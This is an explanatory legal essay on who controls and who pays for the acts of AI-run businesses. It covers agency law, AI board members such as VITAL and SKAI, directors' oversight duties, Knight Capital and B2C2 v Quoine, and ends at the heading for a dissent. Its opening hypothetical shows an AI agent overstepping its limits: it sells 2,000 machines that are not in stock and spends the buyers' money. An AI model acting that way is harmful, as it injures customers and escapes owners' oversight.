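# Liability and control when business functions are run by AI systems

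## Who runs a company and who pays for its wrongs

Company law determines whose decisions count as the company's own and who pays when those decisions injure someone. Judges and legislators developed these rules for firms in which people make the decisions. Software now makes some of them, from trading to answering customers, and in a few small businesses it makes nearly all of them. Lawmakers have drafted only a handful of rules for such businesses, so courts mostly apply the older law of companies and their representatives.

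An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as sending messages, making payments or entering contracts, without a person approving each step. Desai and Riedl (2026) point out in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that earlier chatbots could draft a holiday itinerary, while an agent also books it. Suppose an agent runs an online shop for a company whose only owner put in $10,000 and then turned to other things. The agent advertises an espresso machine at $200, sells 2,000 of them and collects $400,000 before any supplier has confirmed stock, and there turns out to be none. The agent has already spent most of the money on advertising and on a deposit to a supplier that has since closed, leaving $30,000 in the company's account.

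The buyers might claim their money from the company, its owner, its directors if it has any, or the firm that made the underlying AI model. They cannot claim it from the AI agent because, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, an agent cannot pay damages or appear in court. Frankfurt Kurnit considers it unsettled in the United States who is responsible in the agent's place.

### Corporations and LLCs

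A legal person is a human or an organization that can own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (Bayern, 2017) defines it more formally as anything to which the law can ascribe a right, a duty or a power. Calling a company a legal person does not imply that it has a mind, just as, Bayern remarks, nobody thinks it means that two corporations can marry. Because a company is a legal person, the espresso buyers have a contract with the company, which owes them the refunds.

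A company's form determines who makes its decisions. In a corporation, shareholders own the business and elect a board of directors. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, which governs many of the largest American companies, the board manages the business or directs those who do, and every director must be a human being. Holders of a majority of the shares can usually remove directors without giving a reason. Officers, such as a chief executive, do the daily work. The bylaws (the corporation's internal rules) or the board determine how officers are chosen.

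A limited liability company, or LLC, has fewer fixed parts. Its owners, called members, set out how they govern it in a private contract, the operating agreement. Under the default rules in Delaware's *Limited Liability Company Act*, the members manage the company in proportion to their shares of the profits, and each member can bind it. The agreement can replace nearly all of these rules. It can put a manager in charge and allow actions that no member or manager has voted on. A manager can in turn delegate any or all of the job to others, even irrevocably. Delaware's stated policy is to give "maximum effect" to LLC agreements and freedom of contract. Lawyers looking for a way to put software in charge of a company, even an LLC with no members, tend to start from this form because it is so flexible.

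Owners of both forms have limited liability, which means they can lose what they invested but do not owe the company's debts. The shop's owner loses $10,000 but keeps the house. The usual justification is that few people would fund a business they do not run if one bad contract could cost them everything they own. But limited liability also shifts some losses to outsiders. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2019), a study of industrial pollution, found that emissions rose at plants whose parent companies had gained firmer protection from clean-up costs. One explanation discussed in the paper is that the parents spent less on pollution control once they no longer bore the full cost of the damage.

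### How an act becomes the company's act

A company can act only through someone or something else. Attribution is the legal step of treating the act or knowledge of one person or program as that of a company or another person. Agency law supplies the rules for human representatives. The standard American summary is the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006). Under its definition, agency arises when two persons agree that one, the agent, will act on behalf of the other, the principal, and under the principal's control. This sense of "agent" is much older than the one in "AI agent", and the two differ.

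An agent has actual authority when the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants the act. Desai and Riedl give the example of an assistant whose boss says that an urgent document must reach a city 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant pays FedEx $150, though the post would have cost $75. The boss never mentioned price, but the assistant probably had authority to spend the money, because a reasonable person would have understood the instruction to allow it.

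Apparent authority protects a third party who reasonably believes that an agent has authority and can trace that belief to something the principal did. DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* discusses one case in which this protection failed and one in which it held. In the first, a seller of scrap railcars dealt with a man whose e-mail address carried the domain name of a company called Recovery Express. His check for $115,757.36 bounced, and the seller sued Recovery Express. The seller lost because an e-mail address alone gave no reasonable ground to think that the man could commit the company to such a purchase. In the second, from 1917, Thomas Edison's record company had told its agent to hire singers only on terms that tied their pay to the takings of each recital. The agent hired them on ordinary terms, and the company had to honor those terms because the singers had no reason to suspect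 such an odd restriction. By the same reasoning, a hidden instruction to the shop's software never to sell out-of-stock goods would be a poor defense against a buyer who saw only the shop's website.

An employer is liable for torts (civil wrongs other than breach of contract) that an employee commits within the scope of employment, even if the employer did nothing wrong itself. The employer is not liable for torts the employee commits during a frolic, an independent course of conduct that serves no purpose of the employer.

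### Software as a tool

These rules do not apply directly to an AI agent, because both parties to an agency relationship must be persons. DeMott classes a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, like a typewriter or a fax machine, even if it malfunctions unexpectedly. A program also cannot go on a frolic. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 fits this view. As the law firm Baker McKenzie explains, a contract does not fail under the Act merely because an "electronic agent" formed it, provided that the program's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. The espresso company therefore formed 2,000 contracts and breached all of them.

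Treating an AI system as a tool serves victims well in contract, but in tort it can serve them worse than the rule for employees. An employer is liable for an employee's carelessness, but a tool cannot be careless, so the victim ordinarily has to show that the user chose, tested or supervised it badly, or that its maker sold a defective product. Whether courts will extend the employer's rule to software is uncertain. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a founder whose AI agents build a start-up's product and investor pitch, and treats the founder's liability for the agents' conduct as an open problem.

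Claims against the software's maker are difficult too, because product liability law grew up around physical goods. A plaintiff could still argue that the design lacked a human check on risky actions, or that the vendor gave too little warning of the system's limits. Frankfurt Kurnit also points to *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a federal court in California allowed discrimination claims to proceed against a vendor of applicant-screening software, on the theory that the vendor had acted as the employers' agent. Workday can legally be an agent because it is a company, even if its program cannot be one.

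The comparison with a typewriter weakens as the software does more, since nobody can list in advance all the responses a language model can produce. Desai and Riedl nonetheless reject treating such software as a human agent, because it gives no consent and is not deterred by the threats that discipline human agents, such as lost pay or a lawsuit. They prefer technical limits on what the software can do. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes systems whose parts have several owners, none of whom directly determines how the whole behaves. In *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, Farrar (2026) reports the Harvard lecturer Jordi Weinstock as saying that one human instruction may pass to thousands of subagents, after which nobody can easily reconstruct who caused what.

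*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) identifies two ways in which responsibility can then fail. A known user may deny liability for conduct they neither directed nor foresaw. Or there may be no user to find, because the person or company that deployed the agent has died, dissolved or hidden its identity. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading that the AI caused the harm autonomously, though they can still contest causation and foreseeability. That does little for the victim of an ownerless agent, who has nobody to sue. Weinstock and two colleagues compare dangerous software of this kind to the wolf in medieval English law, which, unlike a dangerous dog, had no owner.

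### When the owners pay

The espresso buyers have a strong claim against the company, but they can recover at most 7.5 cents on the dollar from it, so they will want to collect from the owner too. Under Delaware's Limited Liability Company Act, no member or manager owes the company's debts "solely by reason of" holding that position, but an owner may be liable for some other reason.

Courts can also set aside the liability shield, which lawyers call piercing the veil. In *U.S. v. Bestfoods* (1998), the U.S. Supreme Court described this as a remedy for misuse of the corporate form, most notably for fraud. Sidley's *The Court of Chancery Breaks New Ground in Allowing “Reverse” Veil Piercing* lists the factors that Delaware judges weigh: insolvency, too little capital, mixing of company and personal funds, neglect of corporate formalities, and whether the company is a mere facade. Thin funding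 therefore counts against an owner, but Delaware sets no minimum, and a person can become the sole member of an LLC without contributing any money.

Owners are also liable for their own wrongs. *Bestfoods* concerned the cost of cleaning up a chemical plant that had belonged to a subsidiary of CPC International. Owning the subsidiary and controlling its board did not make CPC liable, but directly managing the plant's pollution would. The Court sent the case back for reconsideration because there was evidence that a CPC representative had played a conspicuous part in handling the toxic risks. This form of liability is narrow. According to a separate opinion in *Forsythe v. Clark USA, Inc*, a parent company does not become liable merely by setting general policies and supervising a subsidiary's budget.

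In the shop example, an owner who told the agent to take orders first and look for stock later is at greater risk of liability than one who only supplied money. The less the owner of a software-run business does, the fewer acts a plaintiff can hold against them, until the plaintiff can argue only that it was careless to leave the agent unsupervised.

A company with too few assets to pay the damages or fines a court might order is judgment-proof. Its victims are not fully compensated, and it has less reason to take care. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) draws on the economist Steven Shavell's point that a party that cannot pay in full will disregard any liability beyond its assets. To a company with $30,000, a $400,000 mistake and a $4 million mistake cost the same. Suing the maker of the model solves this only if the maker has enough assets to cover the loss. For the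 biggest AI developers, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) puts that limit at about $20 billion in damages, a sum that insurers could feasibly cover in full or in large part. Making the AI itself a legal person would not add any money to compensate victims. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) warns that victims could be left with claims against "assetless AI defendants" while the people who profit escape liability, unless lawmakers also required something like compulsory insurance.

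### Which state's rules apply

Under the internal affairs doctrine, the law of the state where the shop's company was formed governs relations among the company, its owners and its managers, wherever its buyers live. The Delaware Supreme Court applied the doctrine in *VantagePoint Venture Partners 1996 v. Examen, Inc* (Holland, 2005). VantagePoint held 83 percent of a class of preferred shares in Examen, a Delaware corporation, and wanted to block a merger. California law would have given that class a separate vote, and a California statute by its terms covered outside corporations with most of their business and voting shares in the state. The court held that only Delaware law applied, because managers and investors need to know in advance which rules bind them, and a company's share of Californian business can change from year to year. California applies the doctrine less strictly, according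 to a commentary on JD Supra.

The doctrine does not cover outsiders' claims in contract and tort, so a buyer in Ohio need not accept Delaware's definition of a breach of contract. But it does govern who may run the company, and Bayern concludes that a single permissive state could make software-run businesses possible across the country.

### Control in fact and authority in law

Control in fact means making the decisions a business acts on, while authority in law means being the person or body whose decisions legally bind it. The two have always been separate in some businesses, such as those where a retired founder still tells an obedient board what to do. They are completely separate in the espresso shop, where the software makes every decision without any legal standing and the owner, who has all the authority as sole member, never uses it.

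For any business of this kind, we therefore need to ask who decides, whom the law treats as deciding, and whose assets are available to pay for the result. In the shop's case, the software decides, the law treats the company as deciding, and the assets are the $30,000 in the company's account plus whatever the buyers can recover by proving claims against the owner or the maker of the model.

It is harder to tell who runs a business and who is liable for its wrongs when nobody has registered a company. A smart contract is a program that carries out transactions automatically when its conditions are met. It is stored on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. A decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, is a group that runs assets or a service through smart contracts and the votes of people who hold its tokens. Many DAOs have never registered as a legal entity, and they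 have no board or operating agreement. A court hearing a claim against one must first decide whether the token holders are its owners and whether they have any protection from personal liability.

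## Software on the board: the VITAL algorithm and directors' duties

A registered corporation is an easier case than an unregistered DAO, because a statute puts its board of directors in charge. Since 2014 at least three organizations have announced that a program would take a seat at their board meetings.

### VITAL and its successors

In May 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong fund that invested in treatments for age-related disease, said it had appointed a program called VITAL to its board. The fund had licensed VITAL from a British research agency eight days earlier. The program searched databases of life-science companies for financing trends and predicted which investments would succeed. In its announcement, *Deep Knowledge Venture's Appoints Intelligent Investment Analysis Software VITAL as Board Member* (2014), the fund described VITAL as having "an equal vote on investment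 decisions". Business Insider's *A Venture Capital Firm Just Named An Algorithm To Its Board* counted VITAL as the sixth member and quoted a fund representative as saying the aim was to draw attention to VITAL's development as an independent decision maker.

The fund's later accounts were more modest. In a 2017 interview reproduced in Appier's *Artificial intelligence gets a seat in the boardroom*, managing partner Dmitry Kaminskiy said that the fund treated VITAL as a board member "with observer status". The board had agreed to make no investment that VITAL did not support. Kaminskiy explained that the data did not show what makes a biotechnology company succeed but were good at predicting failure. He believed that without VITAL the fund would have put its money into "overhyped projects" and gone under. *Learning to love the bot* (Kahn, 2019) reported that by 2019 the fund had changed its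 focus and stopped using the program.

VITAL had some control in practice, since a negative result could stop an investment, but it had no legal authority. Its veto came from an agreement among people who could end it at any time. Because VITAL was not a legal person, it could not hold an office, owe the fund any duty or be sued over a bad vote.

International Holding Company (IHC), the largest listed company in the United Arab Emirates, claimed less for its software. IHC (2024) announced that Aiden Insight, a system from the Abu Dhabi company G42, would attend board meetings as a "non-voting observer" and supply data analysis and risk assessments. According to Middle East AI News' *IHC confirms AI board observer as strategic cornerstone*, a second version gave the board strategic recommendations at its meeting on the results for early 2025. The directors do not have to follow these recommendations.

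Kazakhstan's state holding company, Samruk-Kazyna, went further in *First in the Region* (2025), presenting its SKAI system as an independent board member with voting rights. SKAI is built on a Kazakh language model and was given the board's decisions since 2008. *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* (Marabai, 2025) reports that SKAI can vote on strategic and financial decisions. The company holds $96 billion in assets, according to the president's figure in *Kazakhstan Rethinks the Future of Its $96 Billion State Fund* (Smolina, 2026), so a defect in its board's decisions could be expensive.

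Kazakh law allows only natural persons, meaning humans, to sit on a company's board. According to Ospanov (2025), *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, Samruk-Kazyna relies on a special statute under which its sole shareholder, the government, elects the board. Ospanov, a lawyer in Kazakhstan, argues that this statute governs who elects the directors but does not change the general rule on who can be one. He adds that a Kazakh director may not delegate the job, yet a human has to upload SKAI's documents and perhaps sign its ballot when the board votes by post. It is also unclear whether SKAI counts toward a quorum. He advises investors to obtain a written promise of compensation in case a court annuls a decision in which SKAI took part. The stock exchange's notice, KASE's *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026), puts the board at "eight people", which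 matches the list on Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* page only if SKAI is counted.

### Why a program cannot be a director

A Delaware corporation could not give a program a vote on its board, as Samruk-Kazyna did. Section 141(b) of the Delaware Code requires directors to be human and provides that the board acts by a majority of the directors present, so a program's vote could not break a two-two tie among human directors. The corporation also could not avoid the rule through its charter, which can transfer the board's powers only to a "person or persons", or by putting the program on a board committee, whose members must be directors.

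The British rule is looser. Section 155 of the UK's *Companies Act 2006* requires a company to have at least one human director. According to the Act's official notes, the others can be any legal person. A program is not a legal person, but a company is, and section 155 does not stop a corporate director from taking its decisions from software. Parliament has passed a stricter rule requiring every director to be human unless regulations make an exception. The government has not brought it into force and, according to Mondaq's *Directors and ECCTA 2023*, has not set a date. The expected exception would allow corporate directors only if they are British and all their own directors are human, which would largely close the gap.

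An LLC has no board unless its members want one. Its operating agreement can appoint another company as manager, and that company can leave the decisions to software. The software would still not legally be the manager, although Delaware's draft bill of June 2026 would create a type of entity that an AI agent manages.

### Delegating to software and relying on it

Officers do a corporation's daily work under the board's direction, and they can use software to do it. But the board must make some decisions itself. For example, it cannot delegate the approval of a merger that needs a shareholder vote, even to a committee of its own members, so it could hardly delegate that decision to a program.

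*AI Accountability from the Outside In* (Petrin, 2026) gives the fullest recent account of directors' duties when they use AI. Petrin, a Canadian professor of corporate governance, considers such use uncontroversial. He even expects that failing to use an AI tool could become a breach of duty once the tool is common and plainly improves results, with risk management and compliance as likely early areas. It is harder to say when use becomes over-reliance.

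Delaware protects a director who relies in good faith on the company's records, on reports from its officers, employees and committees, or on an outside expert whom the company chose with reasonable care. Petrin concludes that provisions of this kind do not cover AI tools, so a director could not use them to defend relying on a model's mistake. But a model's results often reach the board in an officer's report, and the statute protects reliance on that report. It would probably not protect a director who knew that the officer had copied the model's answer without checking it.

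Petrin argues, by analogy with the rule on experts, that boards must choose an AI system with reasonable care, use it in good faith, ask it only questions within its competence and examine its answers critically. He draws support from *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier* (2026), perhaps the first judgment to comment directly on directors' use of AI. The Federal Court of Australia saw nothing wrong with a board using AI to navigate its papers, but warned against letting AI summaries replace careful reading. The judge wrote that technology "may assist comprehension, but it cannot displace judgment". These remarks were not needed to decide the case, so later courts need not follow them.

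Two American cases from outside company law take different approaches to delegating decisions to software. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's highest court let judges consult a risk-scoring algorithm at sentencing as long as it remained advisory. In *Mobley v. Workday*, the hiring case described earlier, the court objected only to the alleged discriminatory results, not to employers leaving a core function to software. Petrin reads *Mobley* as the more permissive decision but notes that it rests on an anti-discrimination statute. The *Mobley* approach suits work such as pricing 10,000 loans, which a board can hardly review one at a time, while the *Loomis* approach suits decisions that the board can and must make itself, such as whether to sell the company.

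### The business judgment rule

Courts rarely hold directors liable for decisions that turn out badly. Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that the decision served the company. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 141* traces the presumption to the statute that gives the board, rather than the shareholders, the power to manage the company. If directors tested a lending model on past loans, questioned the people who built it and then adopted it, they would ordinarily owe nothing even if the company lost $50 million.

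The business judgment rule does not protect directors who failed to inform themselves. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court required directors to consider "all material information reasonably available to them" before deciding. It found the directors of Trans Union grossly negligent for approving the company's sale after a two-hour meeting, without reading the merger agreement. A board that bought a company because a model scored it 92 out of 100, without asking what the score measured, would be in a similar position. Petrin likewise expects directors to lose the rule's protection when their reliance on AI amounts to a failure to be reasonably informed.

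Directors who lose the presumption may still avoid paying damages, because Delaware lets a corporation's charter exempt them from liability for carelessness, and most large corporations have adopted such a clause. The clause cannot cover bad faith, so the more serious personal risk comes from the duty of oversight, which Delaware courts treat as part of the duty of loyalty.

### The duty of oversight

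The duty takes its name from *Caremark*, a 1996 decision of Delaware's Court of Chancery. It requires directors to set up a system that brings legal and business risks to their attention, and to respond to what it reports. To meet the high threshold for liability under *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), a plaintiff must show that the directors "utterly" failed to put controls in place, or that they had controls and "consciously" failed to monitor them, rather than merely monitoring them poorly.

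Petrin sees signs that the courts are becoming stricter about risks central to a company's business. The leading example is *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), which concerned an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. A pricing model could be as central to a lender as food safety is to an ice-cream maker. Directors also cannot ignore a red flag, a warning sign that a careful observer would see. After a jury found Meta and YouTube liable for addictive design, the Harvard law professor John Coates asked how the companies' boards would respond. Petrin argues that successful lawsuits of this kind put other boards on notice of similar harms.

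### A lender that ignores two warnings

Suppose a Delaware corporation lends money online and its board lets a model set each borrower's interest rate. In March the compliance officer tells the board that Black borrowers are paying more than white borrowers with the same credit record, in breach of credit discrimination law. In September an outside auditor reports the same. The minutes record both warnings but no response. By the end of the year, 4,000 borrowers have overpaid by an average of $600, for a total of $2.4 million, and 3,000 of them took out their loans after the March warning.

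The borrowers' claim for the $2.4 million is against the company, because it made the loans and the model's prices were the company's own. A regulator may also fine the company. It gains little by arguing that no employee chose the higher rates. Petrin finds that courts in AI cases examine how the company designed, tested, controlled and supervised the system, rather than whether the AI itself did wrong.

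He does identify two narrow gaps. A company may escape liability if everyone took reasonable care and the harm was unforeseeable, or if the law requires knowledge or intent that no person had. The second gap is wider in Britain and Canada, where a company's guilt depends on a wrong by an individual senior enough to count as its directing mind. Some American courts instead combine what several employees knew. If the borrowers' claim required intent, the lender might use the second gap as a defense for loans made before March. The defense is much weaker after March, because the whole board knew.

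The directors owe their duty of oversight to the company, and a shareholder would normally enforce it by suing on the company's behalf. Being directors does not by itself give them any duty to the borrowers. The two warnings show that the board had a working reporting system, so the shareholder would have to argue that the directors consciously ignored the warnings. The business judgment rule is a poor defense here because the directors made no decision for a court to respect, and Delaware does not allow a board to knowingly break the law, even when doing so is profitable. The directors would pay any damages to the company, not to the borrowers. Damages would probably cover only losses after the first warning, which means up to $1.8 million in refunds plus any fine.

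Small changes in the facts would further separate the directors' liability from the company's. If the board had responded in March by hiring a qualified auditor, and the auditor had wrongly cleared the model, the directors would probably not be liable, but the company would still owe every refund. If the compliance officer had warned only the chief executive, the shareholder would have a stronger case against the chief executive than against the board, because a Delaware court confirmed in a 2023 case about McDonald's that officers also have oversight duties.

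### Whether the existing duties are enough

*Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) studies companies that adopt AI in several common-law countries, including Britain, Ireland and Australia. It concludes that the general duty to act in the company's best interests is flexible enough for AI, but that lawsuits over this duty are extremely rare and boards' decisions about AI are "pretty watertight from challenge". Where courts judge directors by their own beliefs, as in Ireland, a challenge needs unusual facts, such as directors who never considered the company's interests or a director who acted in bad faith. The paper gives the hypothetical example of a technology committee chair who hides an audit that found faults in an AI system, so that the board approves a wider roll-out. A decision to use AI for unlawful surveillance, or to exaggerate the company's use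 of AI in public documents, would also be hard to defend.

This is limited reassurance, because a duty that courts almost never enforce can accommodate any technology. Petrin also thinks that AI has not yet transformed directors' duties, but he takes seriously the objection that these duties fail when nobody on the board can understand the system. Directors may not know how a tool was built, whether its information was complete or which alternatives it evaluated. An opaque system can also hide warning signs, and if directors could not foresee a harm, a plaintiff will struggle to prove a breach.

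Kahn illustrates the dilemma with two cases. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move so strange that experts took it for a mistake, and it won the game. Pilots of the Boeing 737 Max did not fully understand an automated system that was acting on faulty sensor data, and two aircraft crashed. A board that rejected every recommendation it could not explain would miss some good ones, but accepting them all would eventually lead to a serious failure.

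The lending example suggests that the objection is too broad. The directors did not need to understand the model to understand a report that one group was paying more than another. Existing duties can work where someone measures the results and knows what to look for. They are much weaker against a rare or new kind of harm, because there are no earlier figures that would reveal it. Delaware's test also depends on what directors consciously ignored, so once a board has a basic reporting system, the law gives it little reason to pay for one that would find more problems.

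In the long term, Petrin would have the law rely less on personal fault. Companies would owe a duty to use AI safely even if no individual had made a mistake, and managers would be responsible mainly for the quality of the controls. This would help the lender's borrowers but do little for customers of a company with no money, such as the espresso shop.

### The people behind the software

British law can also apply to those who direct a company without a valid seat on its board. A de facto director acts as a director without a proper appointment. A shadow director is a person whose instructions the directors are accustomed to follow. For example, if a company has no human director and does not comply with an official order to appoint one, a shadow director can face the same fine as the company's officers under the Companies Act.

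A program cannot be a shadow director, because the definition requires a person, but its developer or operator might be one. The case against a developer is usually weak. A firm that sells the same model to thousands of customers does not know what their boards are deciding, and a model's answer to a director's question is closer to advice than to an instruction. The Act also exempts professional advice.

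An operator who sets the system's goals for one particular company, selects its data and can alter its recommendations is a better candidate. The people who configure a system like SKAI could be in this position if they could shape its vote and the other directors regularly followed that vote. A claimant would have to prove that the directors did so regularly. Evidence that they weighed each recommendation and rejected some would help both the operator and the directors.

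## Automated trading: Knight Capital and B2C2 v Quoine

A director can reject a program's recommendation before the company acts on it. An automated trading firm gives up that chance, because its programs place orders within milliseconds and each completed order binds the firm. People still write the programs, set limits on them and can switch them off. When a program trades disastrously or illegally, courts and regulators have to decide which of those human acts or omissions are legally relevant.

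### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital Americas, a broker in New Jersey, accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. On August 1, 2012, one of its programs bought and sold shares that nobody had ordered, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, sets out the causes step by step in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

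The program, SMARS, was a router. It took a customer's order, known as a parent order, and sent smaller child orders to the exchanges until it had filled the whole amount. SMARS also contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop it once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test Power Peg again. Without the counter, Power Peg would send child orders indefinitely if anything switched it on.

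In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a new New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders. It wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting on an order) that had once activated Power Peg. From July 27, Knight installed the new code in stages on the eight servers that ran SMARS, but a technician missed one. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring it. The same flag now activated the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

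Knight had a chance to find the mistake before trading began. From about 8:01 on the morning of August 1, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 e-mails citing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. After the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but the eighth sent child orders continuously. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete, but this information never reached SMARS.

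Senior staff saw a large position building up in an account that held trades the system could not match to a customer's order. The account had a limit of $2 million, but nothing connected the limit to the router, SMARS. The monitoring tool did not display the limits, raised no automatic alarm and lagged when trading was heavy. Staff looked for the fault while SMARS was still sending orders. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

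Knight stopped the orders about 45 minutes after they began. By then, SMARS had turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares. Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold short (sold without owning) about $3.15 billion of others. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10 percent. Other investors trading in those minutes got better or worse prices than they otherwise would have.

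### Liability for missing controls

The SEC's case rested mainly on the Market Access Rule, or Rule 15c3-5, which it had adopted in November 2010. The rule requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to maintain controls and supervisory procedures "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of that access. The controls must block erroneous orders and orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit for the firm or a customer. The broker must also describe its controls in writing and review them regularly, and its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

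Knight fell short on each of these points. It checked orders before they reached SMARS, but had no control to compare the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. It had no firm-wide capital limit that could stop an order automatically, and no adequate procedures for installing code on SMARS or for deciding when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Its written description of its controls was incomplete, and in its reviews it had never considered that SMARS might fail. The chief executive certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls did comply. The SEC accepted that this was an unintentional drafting error but still counted it as a violation.

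None of these breaches depended on the intent of SMARS or anyone at Knight on August 1. The SEC did find that Knight had acted "willfully", but in securities law this requires only that a person with a duty knows what they are doing, not that they know they are breaking a rule. The finding also covered violations of two short-sale rules, because SMARS had marked short sales as ordinary ones and Knight had not arranged to borrow the shares. The SEC found the borrowing violation even though Knight could hardly have arranged to borrow shares for sales it did not know it was making.

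But the Market Access Rule requires only reasonable design, so a broker with good controls could in principle suffer a similar failure without breaking it. Knight's case for that defense was weak. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have averted the whole event. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly quoted prices from leftover test data, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed the problem in that system without asking whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

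Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) announced as its first enforcement action under the rule. Knight also had to hire an independent consultant to review its software and controls. It settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested them. The penalty was under 3 percent of what Knight had already lost on the trades, and that loss was surely the stronger lesson for other brokers.

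Knight could absorb that loss, though with serious damage to its capital. A company with $30,000, like the espresso shop, could not have, and most of the loss would have fallen on whoever had traded with it or given it access to the market. The rule's capital limits partly address this problem because they can stop a program while the firm behind it can still pay, whereas damages are awarded only after the loss has occurred.

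### Two programs trade at 250 times the market price

The SEC could punish Knight without deciding whether any particular trade was valid, but a court has to decide this when one trader wants to keep a trade and the other wants to undo it. The Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide this in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), where programs on both sides had made the disputed contracts while no human was watching.

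Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and was also its main market maker, constantly offering both to buy and to sell so that other traders could find someone to deal with. Its Quoter Program placed these offers using prices from other exchanges. Quoine's chief technical officer estimated that the firm made about 98 percent of the market-making trades on the exchange. B2C2, an English company, traded there with software that one of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had designed almost alone.

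On April 13, 2017, Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update the Quoter Program to match. The program lost access to outside prices and stopped placing orders to trade ether for bitcoin. A warning message should have appeared, but someone had disabled it. By April 19, trading had used up nearly all the remaining orders.

The shortage affected Quoine's exchange software first. Two customers, Pulsar Trading Capital and Yu Tomita, were trading with ether they had borrowed from Quoine. The software continually estimated whether they could repay it, based on the exchange's current offers. With so few offers left, repayment appeared too expensive for them, so the software automatically began buying ether on their behalf at the best available price, however high.

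B2C2's program normally calculated its price from the 20 best orders on the exchange. Boonen had foreseen that there might sometimes be too few orders for the program to work, so he had given it a fallback price for selling ether of 10 bitcoin each. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. On April 19 the program used the fallback price, and Quoine's forced purchases used up the cheaper offers and then reached B2C2's.

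In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin at the market rate, for about 3,092 bitcoin. The exchange's software did not check whether the two customers could afford these purchases. It spent about 3,000 bitcoin on behalf of Pulsar, which owned only about 13.5.

At 6:15 the next morning Boonen sent Quoine an email headed "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Quoine decided the prices were highly abnormal and, with Pulsar's strong encouragement, canceled the trades and took the bitcoin back. B2C2 sued for breach of contract, citing Quoine's terms of use, which described a filled order as "irreversible". Quoine relied on a notice on its website that allowed it to cancel trades made at an "aberrant value". The courts held that the notice was not part of the contract because Quoine had not done enough to bring it to users' attention.

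### The programmer's knowledge

That left the defense of unilateral mistake. In Singapore a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew it. Judges can also set a contract aside if the other party did not know of the mistake but should have, and behaved unconscionably. The first rule would cover a buyer who sees a $2,000 laptop on sale for $20, realizes the seller mistyped the price and orders a hundred.

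The defense depends on what a party knew when the contract was made, but neither side knew of the contracts when the programs made them overnight. Four of the five judges looked instead at the people who had written the programs. Both programs were deterministic, which the court defined as always producing the same output from the same input. Because such a program does only what its programmer has set it to do, the court reasoned that the programmer's state of mind was the relevant one. It therefore attributed Boonen's knowledge to B2C2.

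The relevant period runs from when the program is written until the contract is formed. The majority included the time after the program is written because a programmer, or whoever runs the program, might discover that other traders are making a mistake and leave the program on to profit from it.

The test was whether Boonen, when he set the fallback price, knew or ought to have known that only a mistaken trader would ever accept it, and whether he was trying to take advantage of that. The judges accepted the trial court's finding that he was not. He wanted to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if a trade took place in very unusual conditions. He had also reduced the fallback price twice, from a very high number to 50 bitcoin and then to 10. He thought it unlikely that anyone would trade at that price and had never considered the position of customers who traded with borrowed ether.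 His e-mail did not help Quoine either, since he wrote it after the trades. The majority thought that someone who had planned to exploit such an error would not have reacted that way.

The majority also doubted that the two customers had made the kind of mistake that could invalidate the trades. Both programs had worked as written, and the customers' only error was assuming that the exchange would work properly. The judges compared Quoine's failure to a false statement by Quoine to its own customers, for which B2C2 was not responsible. Quoine had therefore breached its contract. The court rejected B2C2's claim that Quoine had held the bitcoin on trust, and it left the amount of damages for a later stage.

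Responsibility thus fell on Quoine, whose system had failed, although B2C2 had done little to deserve its gain. The majority left some room for other outcomes. It described the traders as content to accept whatever their programs did, at least while the programs stayed within their programmed limits. A trader whose program had malfunctioned, as Knight's did, might argue that it had not agreed to accept the resulting trades.

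### Lord Mance's dissent

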